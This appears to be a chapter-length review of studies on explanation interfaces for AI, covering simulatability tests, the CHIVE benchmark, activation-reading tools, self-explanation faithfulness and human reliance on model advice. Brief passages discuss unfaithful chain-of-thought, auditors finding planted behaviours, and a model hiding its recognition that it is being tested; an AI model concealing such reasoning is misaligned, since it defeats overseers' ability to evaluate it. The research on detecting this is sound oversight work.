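Many comparisons change both the presentation and what users can do with it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check a language model's solutions to school maths problems. Each student checked ten solutions in one of four formats: plain text, text divided into steps, lines of code-like text, or a diagram showing the quantities as connected nodes. The students had to decide whether each solution was right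 and, if not, find the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdict | Correct step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text for verdicts and for finding the step, but none was significantly faster. Verdict scores did not differ significantly among the three.

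The interactive formats had several advantages over plain text besides the diagram. They put the problem next to the solution, summarised its key quantities, gave each quantity its own colour and had buttons for moving through the steps. Any of these, rather than the diagram, could have produced much of the gain. Testing a plain-text version with the same summary and colours would help to show which did.

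Nine of the ten solutions contained an error that the researchers had planted. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would therefore have scored 90% for verdicts, which is higher than any group's average. So the interactive formats might simply have made students more suspicious. The results for finding the step are stronger evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't locate an error. (Zhou and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, steps and times. At least two of the three are probably misprints.)

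*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) kept the underlying information more nearly constant. It compared a chat assistant with a dashboard for examining the same model, a decision tree that predicts heart disease. Both interfaces offered SHAP scores, what-if changes, and examples of changes that would reverse a prediction. In the chat, a language model chose which calculation to run, and therefore which numbers the user saw. A fixed template displayed the results, which the language model never received and so couldn't misreport.

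The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds, then discarded five sets of answers that showed signs of AI use or other bad faith. The remaining five people each answered six questions per interface, about different patients.

| Question | Chat assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the model (chat) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 correct, 1 named the wrong model | 2 substantive answers, 1 fragment, 2 could not find it |
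| What does the model predict for this patient? | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| Which factor contributed most? | 4 gave the patient's top factor | 5 gave the model's overall top factor |
| Is that factor meaningful to you? | No single right answer | No single right answer |
| What happens if one factor changes? | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| What else would change the prediction? | 5 substantive answers | 4 substantive answers, 1 gave up |

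A single overall score would hide this pattern. Both interfaces worked perfectly when the user needed one prediction. The gap was clearest on the question about the most important factor. The assistant returned scores for the individual patient, while the dashboard showed these scores next to a ranking for the whole model. Barbu and colleagues conclude that participants could not tell whether to use the scores or the ranking. That is plausible, but one participant's comment that "average of population should probably be excluded as the starting point" sounds more like uncertainty about how to read the patient's own chart. The gap on the first question is harder to interpret because the two interfaces came with different questions.

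The assistant also caused a new kind of error. The person who named the wrong model answered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model running the chat, instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who confuses the two can't sensibly judge how reliable the predictions are.

Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust or likely future use. All three interviewees wanted a combination of chat and dashboard. The study had only five participants, so these results are best treated as ideas for a larger study.

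### Controls that reveal and controls that recalculate

Some interactive controls only show or hide what the method has already computed. Others run the model again and give the user new information. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied both with 24 people, using mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. The explanations were heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and prototypes, which are important regions taken from training images. Each came in four versions:

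- a static picture;
- a slider that hid the less important parts;
- details that appeared when the user hovered, such as the name or location of a body part;
- menus for editing the bird, for example by changing its wing from red to blue, with an updated prediction and explanation.

Participants preferred the hover details to the static picture, but their views of the editing menus were mixed. The six menus had two options each, which allowed 64 different birds, and 12 participants found editing overwhelming. However, 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning, and six participants used it to clear up a misunderstanding about the static concept chart. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and then changed it back, which is a sensible way to isolate an effect. But participants' ratings of how well each version helped them understand the model did not differ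 significantly.

These results are ratings and interview comments, so they can't show whether any version improved performance. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that the static and interactive versions are not directly comparable. The heatmap slider, for instance, gave users a new action but replaced the colour scale with a plain mask, which removed some information.

Users can also prefer an interactive display for reasons other than its interactivity. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that shows several analyses of a language model's internals, with explanations written by a second model. Eidt and Feldhus tested it on 18 computer science students. In interviews, the students praised a 3D map that placed their prompt among different kinds of task and a tool for exploring part of a circuit, but found the attribution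 heatmap confusing. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that users prefer interactive displays to static ones, but these displays also showed different analyses.

However, these displays showed the results of different analyses, so the students may have disliked the information in the heatmap rather than its form. The heatmap was also interactive, according to Eidt and Feldhus. The students answered comprehension questions after using each page. Novices averaged 95% and experts 100%, so a better display could hardly have raised the scores.

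### When a result applies to the method

If a study finds that people do no better with SHAP scores in a force plot than with no explanation, the result applies only to that version of SHAP in that kind of plot. A bar chart might have worked better, as Collaris and colleagues' results suggest, and a different version of SHAP would have produced different scores. Similarly, if researchers give auditors only the machine-written label for each SAE feature, they are testing the labels as much as the features. An AI auditor's success can also depend on how developers wrap a tool for it.

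Changing the display can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Imagine that users score 62% with method A and 70% with method B when both use force plots, but 75% with A and 68% with B when both use bar charts. A study with only force plots would recommend B, although A with a bar chart is the best of the four combinations. A fairer comparison gives each method its best available display:

$$\max_d P(i_A,d,a) > \max_d P(i_B,d,a)$$

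Testing two reasonable displays for each method would be enough to show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the display. Nobody can test every display, and each extra condition requires more participants, which Collaris and colleagues estimated at about 100 for their study.

Defenders of single-display tests could reply that if a method reveals what a model is doing, users should benefit even from a poor display, so a failure with an ordinary one counts against the method. Some evidence supports this. Bar charts and waterfall plots produced similar results, redesigning the plots did not help, and all of Barbu and colleagues' participants found the patient's prediction with either interface. Many people also use a method's default plots, so a failure with those matters in practice even if a better display is possible.

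But the reply is convincing only when users can extract the information without much effort. Barbu and colleagues' dashboard contained each patient's own scores, yet all five participants answered with the model's overall top factor. The effort required depends on the display, so we can't call a method's information strong or weak for a user without considering how that user will see it.

Users' failure at a task is much stronger evidence against a method when its output lacks the information the task requires. Better plots could not have taught Collaris and colleagues' participants what a higher crime rate would do to the predicted price, because SHAP scores don't contain that information. Researchers can often check for this before recruiting participants, by asking whether an expert with unlimited time, or a program, could do the task from the method's output. If not, no display of that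 output will make the method suitable for the task. If the expert or program succeeds but ordinary users fail, the researchers should try another display before they reject the method.

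## Helping someone predict what a model will do

Predicting a model's behaviour is a convenient task for comparing interfaces, because researchers can check predictions by running the model. It also matters in practice, since a bank may want to know how a lending model will treat an unusual applicant, or a developer whether rewording a prompt will stop an error.

### Two kinds of prediction

In a test of forward simulatability, a user predicts the model's output for a new input. In a test of counterfactual simulatability, the user sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a particular edit to the input. For example, a user who knows that a model classified a film review as positive might have to predict whether it would still do so if "teary" replaced "bittersweet".

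Users can correctly predict many of a model's outputs without any explanation. For example, most people would guess that a model will classify "a dull, lifeless film" as negative. An explanation should therefore be judged by its uplift, which for this task is how much it increases the share of correct predictions.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes other ways that a test, even with a baseline, can make an explanation look more useful than it is. The explanation may reveal the model's output. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, displays that output, so users must predict outputs for inputs other than the ones explained. If the model is usually right, users may also succeed by giving the true answer, so Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong. They also made users answer every question,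 because otherwise an explanation that applies to only a few easy cases would score well.

### Early tests with people

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new ones, studied the same 16 again with explanations, then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how edits to the inputs would affect the outputs, before and after seeing explanations of the original outputs.

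The study tested five types of explanation: LIME; Anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the model's output; a prototype, or similar example from the model's memory; a series of small edits that would reverse the output; and a combination of all four. Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9. Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points, with a similar margin, but did not help on the forward tests. The combination had no clear effect, although students rated it among the best explanations.

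These two successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for part of a gain. The margins of error are too wide to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods. Students' ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly, although the data do not exclude a weak relationship.

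An explanation can fail a counterfactual test if it correctly states what is sufficient for an output but not what is necessary. For example, Anchor explained the model's verdict on "a bittersweet film" with the rule that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive verdict. After that word was changed to "teary", the rule no longer applied, so it gave students no information about the new verdict.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared two interfaces for helping people predict the activity of a single unit in an image classifier. One showed synthetic feature visualisations, which Olah and colleagues had preferred, and the other showed real images that strongly excite the unit. Participants saw one type or the other and judged which of two new photographs would excite the unit more.

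Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real images, 82% with synthetic ones (feature visualisations), and close to the 50% expected from guessing with neither. They were also faster and more confident with real images. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. Feature visualisations therefore helped considerably, but real images, a simpler display, helped more. Without that comparison, the researchers could have reported only that feature visualisations helped.

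Synthetic images are supposed to isolate causes, which should matter most when a user has to predict the effect of an edit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two versions with the square in different places and chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. Crowdworkers were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including real images. Real images had helped more than synthetic ones in the earlier experiment, but here the two helped about equally. Synthetic images raised accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with more than 30 in the earlier experiment, although both experiments asked about units in the same kind of network.

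*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a larger study, covered nine vision models and found real images more helpful than synthetic ones in every model where it tested both. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks. In two of the models, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with ones just inside those extremes, at about the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with real images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. The participants had learned to recognise the most extreme cases but not how the unit usually behaved. SAE feature pages also show the strongest examples first, so they may have the same weakness, though these experiments involved only images.

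### Explanations that readers can apply to new questions

Language models can explain their answers in words, and a reader may be able to use an explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such predictions are correct. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

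Language models generated questions related to each explanation, and people used the explanation to infer how the explained model would answer them. On yes-or-no questions, their inferences matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. Explanations that people rated as more plausible did not lead to more accurate inferences (the correlation was 0.01 to 0.02), although people's plausibility ratings agreed with one another reasonably well.

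Nobody predicted the answers without the explanations, so the 80% doesn't measure how much the explanations improved prediction. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a knowledgeable reader who ignored the explanations might have done nearly as well. Chen and colleagues also excluded about two in five of the related questions they generated, because the explanation implied no answer to them. Their score measures how often an explanation misleads a reader who can apply it, but not how much it helps over a full set of questions.

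Later researchers often planted a cue in a prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and tested whether the model's explanation revealed the cue's influence. Removing the cue shows whether it mattered, so the right answer is easy to establish. But success with planted cues may not extend to other causes. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict their answers. The training improved the second model's score by 35 points with planted cues but only 2 points with more general changes to the question. (The two scores use different formulas, and the general questions were ones that the second model found surprising, so the gap is only a rough guide.)

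### Finding surprising behaviours and their causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a test from behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, uses AI agents to find odd behaviours in ordinary conversations and work out which parts of the prompt affect them. It has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The system runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the evaluation, it used 4,714 prompts and collected 30 replies to each.
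2. **Screening.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single reply, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigation.** An agent edits the prompt, collects another 30 replies and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, including ones meant to rule out rival explanations.
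4. **Verification.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion. Only investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10 go into the evaluation.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's reply gave the range as 2 to 9, and this kind of error appeared in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, which left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names "max" and "min" suggest.

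From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues create up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Let $r_0$ be the frequency with the original prompt and $r_1$ the frequency after the edit. They label a claim true or false only if the result is clear:

$$|r_1-r_0| \ge 0.50 \Rightarrow \text{true}, \qquad |r_1-r_0| \le 0.15 \Rightarrow \text{false}$$

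They discard results between these thresholds, which reduces the chance that random variation in the replies will produce a wrong label. Several edits to the `randomNum` prompt show how the thresholds work:

| Edit | Replies with the error | Change from 26 of 30 | Possible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 1 of 30 | 83 points | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 13 of 30 | 43 points | None |
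| Rename the parameters `upper` and `lower` | 17 of 30 | 30 points | None |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 22 of 30 | 13 points | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 28 of 30 | 7 points | False |

The false claims are plausible, because the agent considered each edit promising enough to test. For example, someone might well expect an explanatory comment to fix the error. The true labels come from measured frequencies, so they don't depend on the agent's theory about the cause.

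Three more filters remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits that change several things at once, and effects that a second agent could not reproduce. For Gemma, these filters and a step to balance true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. Each investigation behind an evaluation set cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the target model.

### No uplift from three ways of reading activations

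The user in the main experiment was an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8. It read the conversation, including the target model's reply, and estimated the probability that a claim was true. The main score was AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

Karvonen and colleagues compared three interfaces against a baseline in which the agent had only the transcript and scored 0.814. An activation oracle answered the agent's questions about activations from a chosen part of the conversation. An NLA gave a written description of each activation, and an SAE gave the 15 most active features at each position, with their labels. The agent could use its tool up to five times per claim, choosing up to 32 positions each time with the NLA or SAE.

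None of the tools helped. Agents built on two other companies' models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The NLA and SAE made Gemini significantly worse. For Opus, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions from 16 to 64. AUROC changed by between -0.012 and +0.004 at every setting, and no change was statistically different from zero. The results were similar with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, with the same model when it reasoned before answering, and with all 4,433 unfiltered claims for Gemma.

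The result is more credible because the four researchers had no obvious reason to want their tools to fail. All of them had helped develop activation oracles, and three had helped develop NLAs. The same kinds of tools had also helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

The agent changed some of its answers after using its tools, so it was not simply ignoring them. After using the NLA, it reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four in five of these reversals were to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

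More likely, the tools showed what was in the model's activations but not how one thing caused another. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to check the NLA descriptions for 479 true claims. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behaviour, but only three claims (0.6%) had a description stating that one caused the other. The figure was still only 1.2% when they checked descriptions of every token, not just those the agent had chosen.

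Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information. But adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved AUROC by just 0.001, which suggests that the agent could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript.

Descriptions can help or mislead an agent predicting what a model will do. In one case where they helped, a user pasted code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from finished software. Gemma wrongly explained one odd expression as a trick to stop the computer from optimising the code. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but not decompilers. The agent correctly concluded that Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code, raising its estimate of that probability from 0.25 to 0.72.

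In another case, Gemma had to look up goals on Twitch, a video streaming site, for a user who hadn't named a channel. It chose "xqc", a famous streamer, after copying the name from the default setting of another tool in the prompt. Changing that setting ended the behaviour. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly inferred that Gemma had thought of one. With only the transcript, the agent had leaned slightly towards the correct answer, at 0.56, but the descriptions lowered its estimate to 0.32. They may have accurately reflected what Gemma associated with the name, but they didn't show where Gemma had found it.

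### How far the null result reaches

Anyone who can run the model could test the edit instead of predicting its effect. Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test has no direct use. They defend it as a substitute for cases where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. If a tool fails when the answer is known, people have less reason to rely on it when the answer is unknown.

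This defence is reasonable, but every cause in CHIVE is something in the prompt, so an agent with only the transcript can see all the candidates. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested may leave no trace in the text, and a tool that reads activations would then have more to add. Karvonen and colleagues themselves describe the overlap between the two kinds of cause as the main uncertainty. The null result should therefore lower confidence in these tools for explaining hidden reasoning, but less than it does for explaining the effects of a prompt. To explain those effects, a developer would do better to edit the prompt and collect more replies.

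The agents could not intervene on the model, which excluded steering and other ways of changing activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that changing the prompt would reveal the answer, and changing the activations would come close to doing so. The restriction makes sense for a test of prediction, but it means the result is not evidence about steering controls, which are useful because a user can try something and see what happens.

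It also means that nobody knows the highest score an agent could reach without running the edits. If 0.814 were already near the limit, no tool could have helped much. There is some evidence of room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on thousands of CHIVE claims about their own behaviour, and these models slightly outperformed Opus on unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC. They did not clearly outperform it on the filtered claims, so this is only weak evidence about the main test.

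All three tools read activations. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because they had worked in earlier audits. They suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes. If so, a user may need access to the model's weights or circuits. Attribution graphs are an obvious candidate for a future test because they show connections between features, which the NLA descriptions lacked. The graphs would still need to be readable, and they don't show why the model moved information between tokens, which could matter in cases like "xqc".

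Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to help the agent get more from the tools, but none produced uplift. They revised the instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, improve the prompts and settings overnight. For short conversations, they also gave the agent the NLA's description of every token at once, so that it could not miss anything by choosing the wrong positions. For Qwen3-8B, they trained extra activation oracles.

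These attempts make a simple fault in the instructions unlikely, but other possibilities remain. Training the tools on CHIVE's own data, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, might get them to report causes. The SAE test used existing machine-written labels, so better labels could make the same features more useful. The users were all AI agents, and people might use the descriptions differently, though there is no particular reason to expect them to find causal statements that the descriptions don't contain.

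### When a model's own explanation helps

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a more positive result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested explanations that language models wrote about their own decisions. They gave 18 models short profiles based on tables of data. A profile might list a patient's age, type of chest pain and blood pressure, and the model had to decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a real profile that differed from the first in at most two facts, first without the explanation and then with it.

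The explanations improved predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Since a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

A rise from 75% to 83%, for example, is 8 points out of a possible 25, or 32%. The 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The average varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

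Most of this gain seems to require only a sensible account of why someone might give the model's answer, not knowledge of how the model reached it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for models in the GPT-5 family. Across the five families, explanations from other models provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference was statistically significant, and they interpret it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves.

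The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps with prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and another model predicted their answers to different questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the models' answers.

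| Explanation | Gain for the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Fluent rewriting of the attribution result | About 2 points |
| The most influential words | -1 to +1 point |

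Isolated words probably gave too little context, and adding them to the sentence made it less helpful. Better prose did not make the attribution result more useful either. The large gain from reasoning needs some caution, however. In one example, the reasoning came close to giving away the answer. The new question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office. As in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, much of the benefit also carried over to other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18 on average.

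The positive results for self-explanations and the null result for activation tools came from very different tasks, so they do not show that self-explanations are the better interface. Karvonen and colleagues also tried self-explanations on CHIVE claims, with two Qwen models as targets. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictors. After the models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with confident, specific errors. So self-explanations did no better than the activation tools on the same kind of question.

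Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain this. A patient's profile is a short list of facts, and an explanation such as "age was the main risk" applies directly to a profile in which only the age has changed. CHIVE's conversations are longer, and many of its behaviours are mistakes. A model that misreads `randomNum` because of the function's parameter names is unlikely to mention those names when asked to explain itself. The predictors may also matter, since those in Mayne and colleagues' study were not the strongest models available and had more to gain from help.

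Even on the easier task, explanations that improve predictions on average can still fail seriously in some cases. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

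## Helping someone decide when to follow a model's advice

When a model advises and a person decides, a useful interface helps the person accept good advice and reject bad advice. A user who can predict a model's answer may still not know whether it is right. For example, a doctor might correctly expect a program to flag a scan as cancerous but not know whether to believe it.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and team accuracy

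Reliance is how often a user follows a model's advice, counted separately for right and wrong advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A person and a model show complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone.

In yes-or-no decisions, a user who rejects wrong advice automatically gives the right answer. Let $p$ be the share of cases the model gets right, $a$ the share of right advice the user follows, and $r$ the share of wrong advice the user rejects. The team's accuracy is then

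$$\text{Acc}_{\text{team}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases and the person alone in 70%. With display A, the team is right in 95% of the cases the model gets right and 10% of the cases it gets wrong, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78%. With display B, those rates are 90% and 50%, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 82%.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | All advice followed | Team accuracy |
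|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 94% | 78% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |

Only B beats the model alone, although users agree with the model more often with A. To beat the model, the errors that users catch must outnumber the right answers they throw away:

$$(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-a)$$

This gets harder as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time, a user who rejects 3% of its right advice must catch more than 57% of its errors to be more accurate than the model alone. With more than two options, the user must also find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Researchers call the share of the model's errors that the user corrects "error recovery", and it replaces $r$ in the formula.

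$r$ can be low even when users judge well. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the model is sensible even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. They therefore prefer to judge a user's strategy by its expected accuracy, and a team by its overall performance.

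### Trust and preference as poor guides

Measuring $a$ and $r$ takes an experiment in which people make decisions. Many researchers have used quicker substitutes, such as asking people to predict the model's output or to say which explanation they trust more. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these substitutes lead to the same conclusions as decision experiments.

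Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of plates it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the substitute task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's advice and its explanations.

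People who predicted the AI's decisions did equally well with both explanations, and 62% preferred the photographs. Among people making the decisions themselves, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the AI more with the lists. But when the AI's advice was wrong, these people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs. When the advice was right, they answered correctly 81% of the time with the lists and 78% with the photographs.

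The formula above puts the team's accuracy at about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists. People without AI were 46% accurate, so the advice helped a great deal, but the AI alone was slightly more accurate than the team, at 75%.

People with explanations also outscored people with advice alone, by 74% to 68%. But only 19 people had advice alone, and the statistical test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Buçinca and colleagues do report that repeating both experiments produced the same main results.

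They suspect that preferences reversed because the two tasks demand different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI, but they can ignore it when judging a plate of food. When 11 other people talked aloud while making the decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations, though the group was small. An interface that does well in a simulatability test could therefore do badly when users are making decisions and can ignore its explanations.

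### Explanations when people and models are equally accurate

Several early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the models in those studies were usually far more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87% and the team 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will raise the team's score, even if it doesn't help them spot the model's errors.

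Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by choosing cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Some crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. Each condition had about 100 people. Those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the model.

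The simplest display showed the model's answer and its confidence. Others added an explanation of that answer or of the two most likely answers. An adaptive display explained both answers only when the model's confidence was low. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for reviews and short written arguments based on a preparation book for the LSAT.

Every kind of human-model team was more accurate than either the person or the model alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model scored 84%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw highlights supporting the model's answer scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

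Explanations had two opposite effects that the overall scores don't show. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could already spot the model's mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues think they may have learned to rely on it less as a result.

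Their baseline was hard to beat. For the reviews, they had adjusted the confidence scores to match how often the model was right, so the scores were a good guide to which answers to doubt. Explanations might have helped more with answers shown without confidence scores.

### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by converting each result into a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is a gap of one percentage point.

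Two meta-analyses tested whether advice with explanations helps people more than advice alone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 9 articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27. Two others compared human-AI teams with the human or the AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI, and AI agents update it by finding new studies and extracting the numbers.

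| Meta-analysis | Person with AI compared with person alone | Person with AI compared with the better of the two | Advice with explanation compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | +0.59 | Not estimated | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | +0.64 | -0.23 | Not estimated |
| Haag, 2026 | +0.52 | Not estimated | +0.09 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | +0.53 | -0.35 | Not estimated |

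AI advice clearly helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations add very little to the advice. Haag found that their benefit was 0.28 in the experiments with the highest risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with the lowest. Attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals (changes that would alter the output) did not differ significantly from one another.

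In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation. The 2024 analysis found no such pattern. The researchers describe the 2026 result as exploratory, and it comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their models, tasks and users.

The user's own skill seems to matter more. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat both the person and the model by 0.46 on average when the person was better than the model, but fell short of the model by 0.54 when the model was better. In one experiment, the model was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and teams identified 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams scored 69%, which was worse than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better are better at judging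 which advice to reject.

Explanations can have an effect even when the average is near zero. An explanation can increase $a$ and reduce $r$ by amounts that cancel out, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues, so researchers need to report the two separately.

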